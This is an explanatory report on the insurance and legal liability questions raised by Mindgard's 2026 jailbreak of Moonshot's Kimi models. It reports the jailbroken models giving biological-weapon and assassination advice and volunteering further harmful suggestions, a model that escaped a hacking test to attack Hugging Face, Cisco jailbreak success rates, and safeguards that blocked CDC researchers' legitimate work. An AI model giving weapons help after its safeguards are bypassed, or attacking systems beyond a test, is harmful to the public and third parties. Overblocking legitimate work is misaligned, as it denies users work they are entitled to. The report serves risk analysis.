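# Insurance questions raised by the Moonshot Kimi bioweapon jailbreak

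## The Kimi jailbreak and the insurance terms it involves

The Kimi jailbreak was a security test in July 2026 in which researchers got two AI models to give advice on making biological weapons. The models, Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm, come from Moonshot, a developer in Beijing. The researchers work for Mindgard, a British company that tests the security of AI systems. A jailbreak is any set of inputs that gets an AI model to give help its safeguards should block.

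No one has reported that the test hurt anybody. The insurance press still covered it, because companies that build or use AI models mostly rely on types of policy that insurers developed for older risks, such as stolen data, faulty software and injured customers. If a jailbreak led to a real loss, it is unclear which of those policies, if any, would cover it.

A jailbreak is one kind of safety-control failure, in which an AI model or service does something its developer's safeguards should have prevented. These failures can happen because an outsider defeats a safeguard or because the company running the model set it up badly. The insurer Brit drew attention to the second cause in *AI: What Recent AI Security Testing Incidents Reveal*, after several models went beyond their intended scope during security tests. In Brit's view, failed or misconfigured controls on what the models could access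 were a bigger problem than the models' abilities.

### From the July test to October

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by the British and American governments' AI testing institutes. Anyone can download the weights (trained parameters) of an open-weight model and run it, subject to its licence. K2.6 was already open-weight, and Moonshot published the K3 weights as planned, though DeepLearning.AI's *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* describes the K3 licence as restrictive.

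Mindgard made its findings that same month. The fullest English account, *Chinese AI Kimi gives bioweapons advice after researchers crack its safety limits* (bdnews24.com, 2026), relays a BBC report. Both models gave advice on biological weapons and on carrying out assassinations, and went beyond what the researchers had requested. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, said that a jailbroken Kimi would offer unrequested recommendations on other "nefarious" topics and become "inventive and creative" about it. The account does not say whether anyone checked that the advice was accurate or usable, which would matter if someone had acted on it.

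Mindgard also said it believed that a compromised K2.6 could let hackers run code on its computing infrastructure and connect to the internet, so that the model could serve as a base for attacks on others. Israel Wullman (2026), in *פרצת אבטחה מסוכנת* ("A dangerous security breach"), an article on the Israeli news site ynet, specifies that the machines were Moonshot's own. Both accounts describe this as a possibility, and neither reports an actual attack on a third party.

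Mindgard emailed Moonshot on 27 July and again a week later, but says it received no answer. It published its findings in a blog post on 12 September. Moonshot contacted Mindgard only after the BBC asked Moonshot for comment at some point in September. The silence after the first email lasted about five to nine weeks, depending on the date of the BBC's request, which bdnews24.com does not give.

The first email went out on the day Moonshot had set as its deadline for releasing the K3 weights. The timing is probably a coincidence, but it matters in practice because a developer can repair the safeguards for every user at once when it runs the model on its own machines, but can't repair copies that other people have already downloaded. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* makes the general point in its headline, and some of the experts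 in the BBC's report said that letting people download Kimi raises the risk of misuse.

Moonshot began an internal review, said it welcomed outside scrutiny, and began discussions with Mindgard. It told Mindgard by email that its models had shown a "high refusal rate" for such requests in its own tests. Wullman adds that Moonshot did not reject the findings but criticised Mindgard for making them public. Garraghan defended the decision to publish, saying that Moonshot had known about the findings since 27 July and that the publication left out the key details of how the researchers had got past the safeguards.

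These two positions conflict less than they seem to. A refusal rate is an average over many requests, so a model can refuse nearly all of them and still comply with someone who keeps looking for a prompt that works. How much weight an insurer should give that rate is a matter of pricing. Mindgard sells AI security testing and has a commercial interest in findings like these, but Moonshot had strong reason to dispute them and, according to Wullman, did not.

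On 24 October Moonshot introduced a newer open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and said it had reduced the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) places the announcement in the context of growing fear of AI-driven hacking. It is unclear whether Mindgard's report contributed to this change, which is much more relevant to the concern about running code than to the biological advice.

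No loss, lawsuit or insurance claim from the jailbreak appears to be public, so any discussion of who would pay is about how policies would apply to hypothetical events.

### The argument in Insurance Business

The link to insurance comes from Rosanes (2026), in *Chinese AI models discussed bioweapons after safety controls failed*, published in the trade publication Insurance Business on 30 September. According to its summary line, Moonshot had been silent for six weeks, and the episode raised questions about AI safety controls which "cyber and tech E&O wordings have yet to answer". A wording is the text of a policy, and E&O stands for errors and omissions. In the article's Australian edition, Rosanes described these as questions "brokers can't yet answer". Brokers advise buyers and place their policies with insurers.

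A policy whose wording has yet to answer these questions may still cover losses from a jailbreak, but the buyer would have to wait for a court or an arbitrator to interpret it to find out. Rosanes tied the questions to the unanswered warning as well as to the jailbreak. Insurers care what a policyholder knew and when, so the six weeks may separately affect cover.

*Insurance Purchasing in the Age of AI*, a guide for corporate risk managers from the large insurer Chubb, treats AI as a multiplier of perils that companies already insure rather than as a new kind of question. On this view, a chatbot that leaks personal information is still a privacy incident, and a model that makes up bad advice may still produce an ordinary E&O loss. Many AI incidents will reach insurers as familiar claims, such as those for fraud, negligent advice or bodily injury.

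Chubb is probably right about most AI losses, but the Kimi jailbreak doesn't fit its view easily. Nobody stole data, and as far as the reports show, nobody broke into a network, since the researchers typed instructions into a product that accepts instructions. Advice on building a weapon is also more dangerous the more accurate it is, whereas negligent advice normally does harm because it is wrong.

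### Three policies that might apply

A cyber policy insures against losses from security failures, data breaches and system outages. It usually includes both first-party and third-party cover. First-party cover pays the policyholder's own costs, such as investigators, data recovery and income lost while systems are down. Third-party cover pays when other people make claims against the policyholder. According to IBM's 2026 report on data breaches, as cited by the insurance broker Burns & Wilcox, AI-enabled attacks made up about a quarter of the malicious breaches IBM studied and cost $6 million on average, compared with $4.99 million for all breaches.

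A technology E&O policy covers claims that a technology product or service failed, or that the policyholder provided it negligently. If a payroll program underpays a client's staff for a year and the client sues, the software company would turn to this policy. British insurers usually call it technology professional indemnity. Many technology companies buy it together with cyber cover, sometimes in a single document, so it is easy to assume that there is no gap between them. In *Chatbots Can Go Awry. Is There an Insurance Hedge for That?*, an article for the Global Association of Risk Professionals, Weldon (2025) described a worry that generative AI creates legal liability that conventional cyber policies don't cover. Weldon's example was a chatbot whose error leads to a wrong medical diagnosis.

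A general liability policy covers claims of bodily injury, property damage and certain other harms to third parties. A typical claim comes from a customer who slips on a wet shop floor. Almost every business has this kind of policy. It matters here because cyber and E&O policies often leave bodily injury out, on the assumption that a general liability policy will cover it.

Companies other than the developer may also need these policies. A deployer, which is a business that builds an AI model into its own product or work, may play no part in designing the safeguards it depends on. Burns & Wilcox points out that the risk also extends to companies whose vendors use AI on their behalf. Such a company might learn which model was involved only after something had gone wrong.

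### How a policy comes to pay or refuse

Every policy has a trigger, the event that must happen before coverage applies. For burglary insurance, the trigger is a theft. For cyber insurance, it is often some form of unauthorised access to a computer system. Much of the argument about jailbreaks is over whether someone who is allowed to use a chatbot gains unauthorised access by prompting it to break its rules.

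Insurers can choose different triggers. Insurance Business' *When chatbots go off-script* describes a product from Armilla, a specialist with backing at the Lloyd's insurance market. Armilla measures a model's performance at the start of the policy and pays if its accuracy, reliability or safety later falls below that benchmark. Nobody has to prove negligence. But this trigger requires a decline, and a safeguard has not declined if the same jailbreak would have worked when the policy began. Insurance Business notes that the design suits hallucinations and gradual drift better than sabotage.

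An exclusion is a clause that removes a stated kind of loss from cover. Household policies, for instance, commonly exclude war. Whether a term is a trigger or an exclusion affects who has to prove that it applies. In American and English courts, the policyholder generally has to show that the loss falls within the cover, and the insurer then has to show that an exclusion applies. In November, *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that AI exclusions were spreading through general liability and E&O policies, and that most clients had not checked whether their policies had one.

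Buyers may miss a change in coverage because an insurer can make it through an endorsement, a clause added to a standard policy to widen or narrow it. The insurer can attach an endorsement at the yearly renewal without touching the main text. A buyer who compares this year's booklet with last year's may therefore see no difference, even though a single extra page at the back has changed what the policy covers. Chubb tells buyers to review their wordings for "exclusion drift", which seems to describe this process.

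A claims-made policy covers claims first made during its term, even if the mistake happened earlier. The mistake must usually have happened after a cut-off date stated in the policy, and the policyholder must report the claim promptly. Suppose an accountant makes an error in a client's tax return in March 2025, and the client discovers it and sues in June 2026. If the policy's conditions are met, the claim is covered by the policy the accountant holds in June 2026, even if the accountant had a different insurer when the error happened.

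E&O policies and the liability half of cyber policies commonly work this way. General liability policies more often go by the date of the injury, so if a customer slips, the policy in force that day pays, however late the lawsuit is filed. Different policies can therefore assign the same event to different years.

The accountant might also spot the error before the client does. Notice of circumstances means telling the insurer about facts that may lead to a claim, so that a later claim falls under the current policy. An accountant who finds the mistake in November 2025 and reports it before the policy expires on 31 December can usually place the 2026 lawsuit in the 2025 policy year. If the accountant keeps quiet and renews, the next insurer will probably ask about known errors and may refuse to pay for one the accountant didn't disclose. An email from a security firm saying it has bypassed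 a model's safeguards may be the kind of fact that calls for such a notice.

### Terms specific to AI risk

Silent AI is AI-related loss that a policy neither expressly covers nor expressly excludes. The term follows "silent cyber", an older label for hacking losses that arose under property and liability policies whose writers had not considered hacking. Silence can favour the buyer, since a broad promise to cover negligence has no obvious exception for negligence involving a language model, but it can also lead to a long dispute. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026), published twelve days before the article on Kimi, reported on a study which warned that silent wording could leave claims in dispute across cyber, E&O and third-party risks. The market was split, with no clear standard for brokers.

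Affirmative AI cover is policy wording that expressly insures stated AI-related losses, rather than leaving the policy silent on them. (Re)in Asia, an insurance news service, gives two examples. Hiscox rewrote its technology professional indemnity policy and described it as the first in the UK to grant clear, affirmative cover for AI-related claims. Relm, a Bermudian start-up, launched three AI liability products covering losses that range from copyright infringement to bodily injury. Because affirmative wording covers only the losses it states, a policy can insure a model's factual errors generously and still not address someone deliberately defeating the model's safeguards.

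Accumulation is the build-up of many insured losses from one shared cause. It worries insurers because their business depends on most policyholders not having losses in the same year. An insurer that sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1 per cent chance of a $1 million loss in any year, can expect to pay $10 million a year on average. If the losses are independent, the total will usually fall within a few million dollars of that, because the standard deviation is about $3.1 million. If instead all 1,000 policyholders depend on the same model, and a single flaw hits either all of them or none, the average is still $10 million, but the insurer can expect to pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the remaining year.

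Real portfolios fall between those two extremes. A popular open-weight model pushes them towards the second, since many products may contain copies of the same weights and a jailbreak that works on one copy has a good chance of working on the rest. Understandably, underwriters raise accumulation early when they discuss AI incidents. Trium Cyber's *When an AI model went rogue* is about a model that escaped a test of its hacking ability and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and had no part in the test. Its author, a cyber underwriter, was less interested in whether this was the first AI-powered breach than in what it implied about accumulation and liability.

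### Four hypothetical losses

Chubb advises buyers to imagine incidents and work out, before renewal, how a claim would proceed under each of their policies. The Kimi episode suits this exercise because it suggests several quite different losses. The four cases below involve invented companies. In all four, the developer resembles Moonshot in that it publishes a model's weights and also runs the model for customers on its own machines. Each business holds ordinary cyber, technology E&O and general liability policies, with no special AI clause unless stated otherwise.

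Case A is a dispute about money between two businesses. A deployer builds a homework assistant on the developer's model and sells it to schools. A pupil jailbreaks the assistant and posts its harmful output online. Nobody is physically hurt, but several schools cancel their contracts and ask for refunds. The deployer then sues the developer for its losses, arguing that the model's safeguards should have prevented the jailbreak. The Geneva Association, a research body that insurers fund, describes the same basic pattern in its work on generative AI, in which a business that uses a technology provider's tool suffers financial harm and the provider may be liable.

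In Case B, somebody jailbreaks a model that the developer hosts and makes it run code on the developer's machines. The code then reaches across the internet into the network of a manufacturer that has never dealt with the developer or used its model. The manufacturer shuts down for four days, pays for investigators and for rebuilding its systems, and demands compensation from the developer. Case B extends the possibility that Mindgard raised about K2.6 by adding a victim.

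The Hugging Face incident is the nearest real event, though it involved no jailbreak. According to Trium Cyber, the people running that test had removed the model's safeguards themselves. When Hugging Face's security staff later asked commercial AI models to help read the attack logs, those models refused. This matters for the manufacturer's costs because safeguards that fail to stop an attacker can apparently still hinder the cleanup.

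In Case C, someone intent on harm jailbreaks a model and uses its help to injure a member of the public. The attacker goes to prison and has no money worth pursuing, so the victim sues the developer for medical costs, lost earnings and suffering. The case involves only one victim and need not involve a biological weapon, which avoids the special rules that many policies have for terrorism and mass-casualty events. Both Garraghan and Alan Woodward, a professor at the University of Surrey, responded to the Kimi findings by calling for more effort to identify and prosecute people who misuse AI. Prosecution would deal with the attacker in Case C but would leave the victim's hospital bills unpaid.

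Case D is closest to what actually happened. A security firm reports a jailbreak to the developer, and as far as anyone can tell, no criminal has used it. No customer complains and nobody sues. The developer still has to hire outside specialists to find out what went wrong, pay its engineers to repair the safeguards, and instruct lawyers when a regulator opens an inquiry. Moonshot's internal review corresponds to the first of those costs, but the regulator's inquiry is hypothetical. The developer spends its own money on all of this before any outsider makes a claim.

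## Who could be liable when a model's safeguards are bypassed

Liability insurance pays what the policyholder legally owes others, and usually the legal costs of contesting the claim. If the developer in Case C owes the injured victim nothing, its insurer has no damages to pay, however broad the policy, though the defence may still be expensive. Case D has no claimant, so liability isn't at issue. In the other three cases, the developer's liability depends mostly on contract and negligence. For physical injuries, it may also depend on product liability, which can require a manufacturer to pay even if it wasn't careless.

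Courts have rarely ruled on jailbreaks, so lawyers have to reason from older disputes over things like fertiliser, car parks and power cables. American and English law are very similar on most of these points, though American rules vary by state.

### Duty of care

To win a negligence claim, the claimant has to prove that the developer owed a duty of care, that it breached the duty, that the breach caused the harm, and that the law awards damages for that kind of harm.

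A business that puts something on the market generally owes reasonable care to anyone it might foreseeably injure, including strangers, which helps the victim in Case C. But the law doesn't usually require one person to stop another from committing a crime. So the developer would describe its mistake as a failure to prevent someone else's attack, while the victim would say the developer's product helped the attacker. The victim's description seems to fit better, because the model generated the help in response to the attacker's requests, but a court could accept either.

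The manufacturer in Case B is also a stranger, but there the attack came from the developer's own servers. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), young offenders escaped from an island camp while their guards slept, and damaged a yacht. The House of Lords held that the Home Office could owe the yacht's owner a duty, because the guards had control over the offenders and the boats nearby were obviously at risk. The developer likewise controls its servers. However, code on the internet can reach almost any business in the world, and judges are wary of duties owed to so large a group.

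The deployer in Case A has a contract with the developer, and the contract will normally settle what they owe each other.

### Breach of duty

A developer breaches its duty if it takes less care than a reasonable developer would. American judges sometimes explain this with a formula from Judge Learned Hand, who wrote in 1947 that a precaution is required when it costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the harm's size. Suppose a $300,000 repair would remove a 1 per cent chance of a $50 million injury claim. The expected loss is $500,000, so a developer that skips the repair looks careless.

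Safeguards can prevent useful work. According to The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, restrictions on Anthropic's Claude blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak. A developer could fairly argue that a model that refused every question about pathogens would also cause harm.

The developer's best evidence on breach is that other developers' safeguards fail too. In *Proprietary Problems* (2026), Conley and Chang, two researchers at the networking company Cisco, tested 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI, using both single prompts and conversations in which the attacker could adapt to the model's replies. Single prompts succeeded 2.2 to 64.9 per cent of the time, depending on the model, and conversations 7.9 to 88.3 per cent, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cisco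 report finds no closed frontier AI model is safe* (2026). CFO Dive quotes the researchers' conclusion that no model in the group "can be characterized as safe under iterative attack".

Cisco didn't test Kimi, but its earlier study of eight open-weight models is probably the closer comparison. Computer Weekly's *Popular LLMs dangerously vulnerable to iterative attacks, says Cisco* reports that attacks carried out over a conversation succeeded between 25.86 and 92.78 per cent of the time. These rates cover many kinds of disallowed output, including hate speech and profanity, so they don't measure how often a model gives weapons advice. Cisco also sells a product for protecting AI systems. Still, if a persistent user can bypass the safeguards of most leading models, one successful jailbreak is weak evidence that a particular developer was careless.

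The same figures can help a claimant, though. The gap between a model that fails 88 per cent of the time and one that fails 8 per cent suggests that better protection was available. Following the industry's usual practice is not a complete defence either. In 1932 Hand's court found tugboat owners at fault for going without working radios that would have warned them of a storm, although few of their competitors supplied radios. In the Cisco tests, the worst result came from xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with its reasoning mode off, but turning the mode on cut its failure rate to 43.5 per cent. The careless party could therefore be whoever chose the setting, who may not be the developer.

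The tests also suggest that Moonshot's "high refusal rate" might prove little. The safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 failed against 2.7 per cent of single prompts but 24.7 per cent of conversations, and Moonshot hasn't said publicly which of the two it measured.

A specific report that nobody answers is much stronger evidence of breach. With an email reporting the weakness, the claimant no longer has to argue that the developer should have found it. The timing could also matter in a claim against Moonshot. K3 was available only on Moonshot's own platform until the day of Mindgard's first email, according to Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope*, so Mindgard had almost certainly tested the hosted version, which Moonshot could still repair.

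Still, an unanswered email doesn't prove negligence. The developer may have been working on a repair without replying, or may have tried and failed to reproduce the result. The claimant also has to connect the report to the harm. If the attacker in Case C used a quite different jailbreak, repairing the reported one might have changed nothing. (The email may also start reporting deadlines under the developer's own insurance, which is a separate matter.)

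### Causation: whether the model made a difference

The claimant must first show that the harm would probably not have happened without the breach. If the attacker in Case C could have found equally good instructions in a library, the developer's carelessness may have made no difference.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) comes fairly close to testing models whose safeguards have already failed, because its models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous requests. The trial randomly assigned 153 people around Boston with almost no laboratory experience to work with the internet alone (76 people) or with the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI (77 people). Participants had eight weeks in a real laboratory to attempt five tasks, three of which together stood in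 for the core work of producing a virus. The staff who assessed the results didn't know who had used AI.

Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent), a difference that chance could easily explain. The AI group did better at growing cells, with 68.8 per cent succeeding against 55.3 per cent, but the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. After pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

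That estimate gives a rough answer on legal causation. When courts accept statistics as proof of causation, they often ask whether the exposure more than doubled the risk, because only then would it have caused more than half of the cases. If people with AI succeed R times as often as people without it, the share of their successes due to AI is (R − 1)/R. That share is about 30 per cent at the study's central figure of R = 1.42, which is too low, and about 62 per cent at R = 2.62, which would be enough. On this evidence alone, a claimant whose attacker was a novice using a mid-2025 model would probably lose on causation.

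However, so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and they studied beginners rather than people with training. They also warned against using the result as a worst-case estimate. AI models have become much stronger since mid-2025, so the trial is weaker evidence about an attack today. Case C might not involve laboratory work, and a log of the attacker's conversation with the model could be far better evidence than any average result.

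### Causation: the attacker's own crime

Even if the model made a difference, the developer can argue that the attacker's deliberate crime broke the chain of causation. A federal appeals court accepted this argument in *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), in which victims of the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing sued the maker of the fertiliser in the bomb. The court reasoned partly that such a bomb was difficult to make, so few people could have committed the crime. The case would be a poor fit for an AI developer's defence if the plaintiffs claimed that the model made a difficult crime easier.

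A defendant can still be liable for harm caused by someone else's crime if the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. Many American courts follow this rule, which appears in the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law. A hotel that fails to repair a broken bedroom lock can't avoid liability by arguing that a burglar chose to come in. Developers put safeguards on weapons questions because they expect some users to ask them, so they would find it hard to argue that such a request was unforeseeable. The Next Web reports that hundreds of users asked ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons after one upgrade, and that OpenAI banned the accounts involved. OpenAI also rates some of its own models as "High" for biological and chemical risk. Such records exist to manage risk, but a claimant could use them to prove that a developer foresaw the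 misuse.

Earlier warnings have mattered a great deal in comparable cases. Before the 1993 attack on the World Trade Center, security advisers had told the Port Authority, which owned the buildings, that a car bomb could come in through the public car park. In 2005 a jury put 68 per cent of the fault on the Port Authority and 32 per cent on the terrorists. New York's highest court threw out the verdict in 2011 because the Port Authority had governmental immunity, which a private AI developer wouldn't have. In *Smith v Littlewoods* (1987), a Scottish appeal to the House of Lords, vandals set fire to an empty cinema and the fire spread to neighbouring buildings. The owner escaped liability, in large part because nobody had told it about earlier break-ins and fires.

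This reasoning would help the claimant in Case B if someone had warned the developer, as Mindgard warned Moonshot about K2.6, that a jailbroken model might run code on its machines. Causation is simpler in Case A because a school's homework assistant should withstand this kind of misbehaviour by a pupil, so a court would likely find it foreseeable.

### The kind of damage

The victim in Case C can most easily establish this element, because negligence law most readily compensates medical costs, lost earnings and suffering. The developer's insurance policies may still exclude bodily injury.

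The rule on pure economic loss would limit the manufacturer's claim in Case B. Pure economic loss is financial loss that doesn't result from injury to the claimant or damage to its property. In *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), contractors cut a power cable and shut down a factory for most of a day. The English Court of Appeal allowed the factory to recover for the metal that spoiled in its furnace and for the profit on that metal, but not for the profit it would have made on later batches. Most American courts draw a similar line. The manufacturer might therefore recover something for its damaged systems, if the court accepts that wiping or corrupting data is property damage, but nothing for much of its four-day shutdown.

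All the losses in Case A are economic. Courts generally look to the contract to decide who bears such losses, especially between two businesses that could have negotiated one. The deployer's claim against the developer therefore depends on what the developer promised, and developers promise little in standard software terms. The schools have a stronger claim against the deployer, because it sold them a product for children and probably described it as suitable. So the deployer may face more serious liability in Case A than the developer, even though it was the original claimant.

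### Product liability in the European Union

Under product liability, an injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) extends this rule to software, including AI systems, whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet. A product is defective if it lacks the safety the public has a right to expect.

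Only individuals can claim under the directive, so businesses can't use it to recover their own losses. Claims are limited to personal injury, damage to property that isn't exclusively for professional use, and loss of private data. These limits rule out Cases A and B and leave Case C. As ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains, a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand will be liable for injuries to people even if it wasn't at fault, but not for money the agent loses.

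In Case C, the manufacturer has little room to use the attacker's crime as a defence against the victim's claim, because the directive does not reduce liability for a defective product when a third party exploits the weakness. Courts can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. The claimant does not have to explain how the AI system works internally.

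It is much less clear whether a jailbreakable model is defective. The directive's recitals, the explanatory passages at its start, cover misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as that of a distracted machine operator. Another recital refers to "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour", and planning an attack isn't lawful. The directive also excludes information from its definition of a product, so a developer could argue that the model's advice was information, like the text of an e-book. The victim would answer that the defect lay in the software that generated it. Both readings are plausible, and the EU's Court of Justice may eventually have to choose between them.

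Free and open-source software falls outside the EU directive if its maker develops or supplies it outside a commercial activity. This exemption probably wouldn't protect a company in Moonshot's position. A product that a business gives away can still count as commercial. The directive's recitals also describe open-source software as free for anyone to use, modify and share, but Moonshot requires some large companies to sign a separate agreement before they use K3 commercially.

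The directive won't apply straightforwardly to the July models. Under the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026), it covers products that first reach the EU market from 9 December 2026, one day earlier than in the original text. K2.6 and K3 came out before then, and older products stay under the 1985 rules, which never made clear whether software was a product. A substantial modification or update after the start date may bring an older product under the new rules, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). A claimant might also argue that each new download is a separate product, but this is untested.

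National governments also have to write the directive into their own law, and many are late. In late summer, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and twelve with drafts. Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reported on 4 December that the Austrian government had still not put a bill before parliament. Claimants generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company, so they would have to rely on the old law in countries that haven't adopted the new one.

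National law still governs negligence claims in Europe. The European Commission proposed a directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October debate in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament demanded the directive's return, while the centre-right argued that the AI Act was enough.

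### Whether a chatbot is a product in American law

American courts have traditionally not applied product liability to ideas and information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two mushroom pickers relied on an encyclopedia, ate a poisonous species and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the book's contents were not a product.

The best-known ruling on chatbots, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, went partly the other way. A mother sued over the suicide of her teenage son, who had talked at length with a companion chatbot. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss her product liability claims, treating the app as a product insofar as the claims concerned defects in its design rather than the ideas and expressions in the conversations. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any appeals court could consider the point, and a trial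 judge's decision doesn't bind other courts.

In a jailbreak such as Case C, the victim could use the distinction in *Garcia* to sue over the safeguards, as a feature of the design, rather than over the advice itself. But nobody had bypassed any safeguards in *Garcia*, and the person who died was the user. The developer would also argue that its customer deliberately misused the product. In American law, that defence tends to fail only if the misuse was foreseeable, so it would raise much the same argument as the one about the attacker's crime.

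### Hosted and downloaded models

How much each company could do to prevent the harm depends largely on where the model runs. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing reporting by MIT Technology Review, notes that Anthropic screens requests to its closed models for hacking and biological weapons risks and can shut down accounts. Downloaded models have no such filters, and nobody can revoke access to them. Researchers have also found it surprisingly easy to retrain a safe open model to comply with harmful requests. The table sets out a likely division of responsibility, though no court has established it.

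| | The developer hosts the model | Someone else runs downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Controls the safeguards, accounts and logs, and can repair a flaw for everyone. The most likely defendant in Cases B and C. | Answers mainly for the model as released and for any warnings it gave. Can publish a safer version but can't replace existing copies. |
| Hosting company | The same company as the developer. | Chooses the filters and settings, monitors use and can close accounts. Takes over much of the developer's responsibility for daily operation. |
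| Deployer | Answers to its customers under its contracts, and for its own choice of model, settings and extra filters. | The same. If it runs or retrains the model itself, it also takes on the host's responsibilities. |
| User | Liable for deliberate harm, but often has no money or is hard to identify. | The same, and may have removed the safeguards on a private copy that keeps no useful logs. |

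Case B changes most between the two columns. If the attacker runs code on a hosting company's machines instead of the developer's, the manufacturer will naturally sue the host. It could still sue the developer for releasing an unsafe model, but the developer would not have controlled the servers, and that control was the main reason for finding that it owed a duty.

*Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* puts K3's weights at 1.5 terabytes, which mostly limits running the model to organisations with large computing facilities. Many businesses will therefore use it through a cloud company. Databricks, an American data company, offers Kimi models and makes its customers responsible for complying with its terms for using them. An insurer that asks only whether a model is open-weight could miss the host's safeguards, which can include filters and account controls much like those of a closed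 model.

A business that retrains a model may become responsible for more than its own additions. Under the new EU rules, someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control can count as the manufacturer of the modified version. Retraining that weakens the safeguards could well count as a substantial modification, because it raises the risk. The business could avoid liability only by proving that the harm came from a part it had not affected, which would be difficult to do with a neural network.

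### The Kimi K3 licence

The licence on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* page at Hugging Face lets anyone use, modify and sell the model free of charge, provided they obey the law. But a company that sells access to models and earns more than $20 million over any 12 months, counting its affiliates, needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Large consumer products must display the name "Kimi K3". The licence does not require licensees to keep the safeguards in place, add filters or report misuse.

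Moonshot supplies the software and its output "as is", without any warranty, and disclaims all liability in contract, tort or otherwise. These terms are a serious obstacle to a claim against Moonshot by a deployer in Case A that downloaded the weights. American courts usually enforce such terms between businesses, and English courts may do so if they find the terms reasonable. The licence doesn't specify which country's law applies, so the parties might have to argue about that first. A large hosting company may have obtained better terms in its separate agreement.

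The disclaimer offers much less protection in the other cases. The manufacturer in Case B and the victim in Case C never accepted the licence, and a contract normally can't take away the rights of people who aren't party to it. EU product liability law also forbids any contractual limit on what a manufacturer owes an injured person.

### Suing a company in China

Even a claimant with a good case against Moonshot could struggle to collect damages. Foreign claimants normally have to deliver the court papers through China's Ministry of Justice, which can take many months, and must persuade their home court that it has jurisdiction over a company in Beijing. If Moonshot has too few assets in the claimant's country, the claimant needs a Chinese court to enforce the judgment. China has no treaty on this with the United States or Britain, but its courts can enforce foreign judgments on the basis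 of reciprocity. A Wuhan court enforced a Californian judgment in 2017, and a Shanghai court enforced an English one in 2022. Claimants still can't count on enforcement, particularly of punitive damages.

Claimants will therefore look for a defendant nearer to them, most obviously the deployer or the hosting company. EU law makes this easier. An injured person can sue the importer of a product from outside the EU, and a company that builds a defective component into its own product is fully liable alongside the component's maker. A European business that builds K3 into a product sold under its own brand could have to compensate the victim in Case C in full.

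The business, or the insurer that paid on its behalf, could then try to recover a share from Moonshot. It would face the same problems serving the claim and enforcing a judgment, as well as a licence that disclaims all liability. The European Union's directive expressly lets small software makers agree with their business customers that the maker won't have to contribute, so one could argue that a larger developer can't rely on such a term.

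## Whether a cyber policy covers a bypassed safeguard

A developer that loses money because of a jailbreak can't assume its cyber insurer will pay. Cyber policies cover the events they define, and insurers mostly wrote those definitions with stolen passwords and viruses in mind. According to the law firm DAC Beachcroft, most cyber policies don't expressly mention AI. Cover for a jailbreak therefore depends on general phrases such as "security failure" and "unauthorised access", which insurers define differently.

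### The parts of a cyber policy

One example is the cyber policy that the town council of Barton-upon-Humber, England, has published in full online. Coalition, which arranges cyber insurance on behalf of larger insurers, sold the council £250,000 of cover for the year to June 2026 at a premium of £177 (Coalition, 2026). The same form has a technology errors and omissions (E&O) section, which the council didn't buy.

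The policy pays first-party costs, including lawyers and forensic investigators after an incident and the restoration of damaged data. If the council's systems go down for more than eight hours, business interruption cover replaces lost profit and pays continuing expenses such as wages. The liability section pays damages and legal costs when somebody sues over a security failure or a leak of private information. Regulatory cover pays for lawyers when an official body investigates, and for fines if the law allows insurers to pay them.

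Nearly all of this coverage depends on a security failure or a data breach. The main exception is business interruption coverage, which an accidental system failure can also trigger. So if a jailbreak isn't a security failure and exposes no data, most of the policy doesn't apply.

### Three definitions compared

Insurers also publish specimen wordings, which are blank policies that buyers can read before they buy. The table compares the council's policy with two of these: Tokio Marine HCC's British *CyberGuard Plus policy* (2026) and an American form from Chubb (2019).

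| | Coalition | Tokio Marine HCC | Chubb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main trigger | "Security failure": the security of computer systems fails, with one of four listed results | "Security Breach": any of five listed events that affect the policyholder's systems | "Network Security Failure": a failure in the activities that protect the policyholder's systems |
| Unauthorised access | Access or use "in a manner that is not authorised by you" | "Unauthorised access to, or unauthorised use of" the policyholder's systems | Unauthorised access or use that is also "malicious or fraudulent" |
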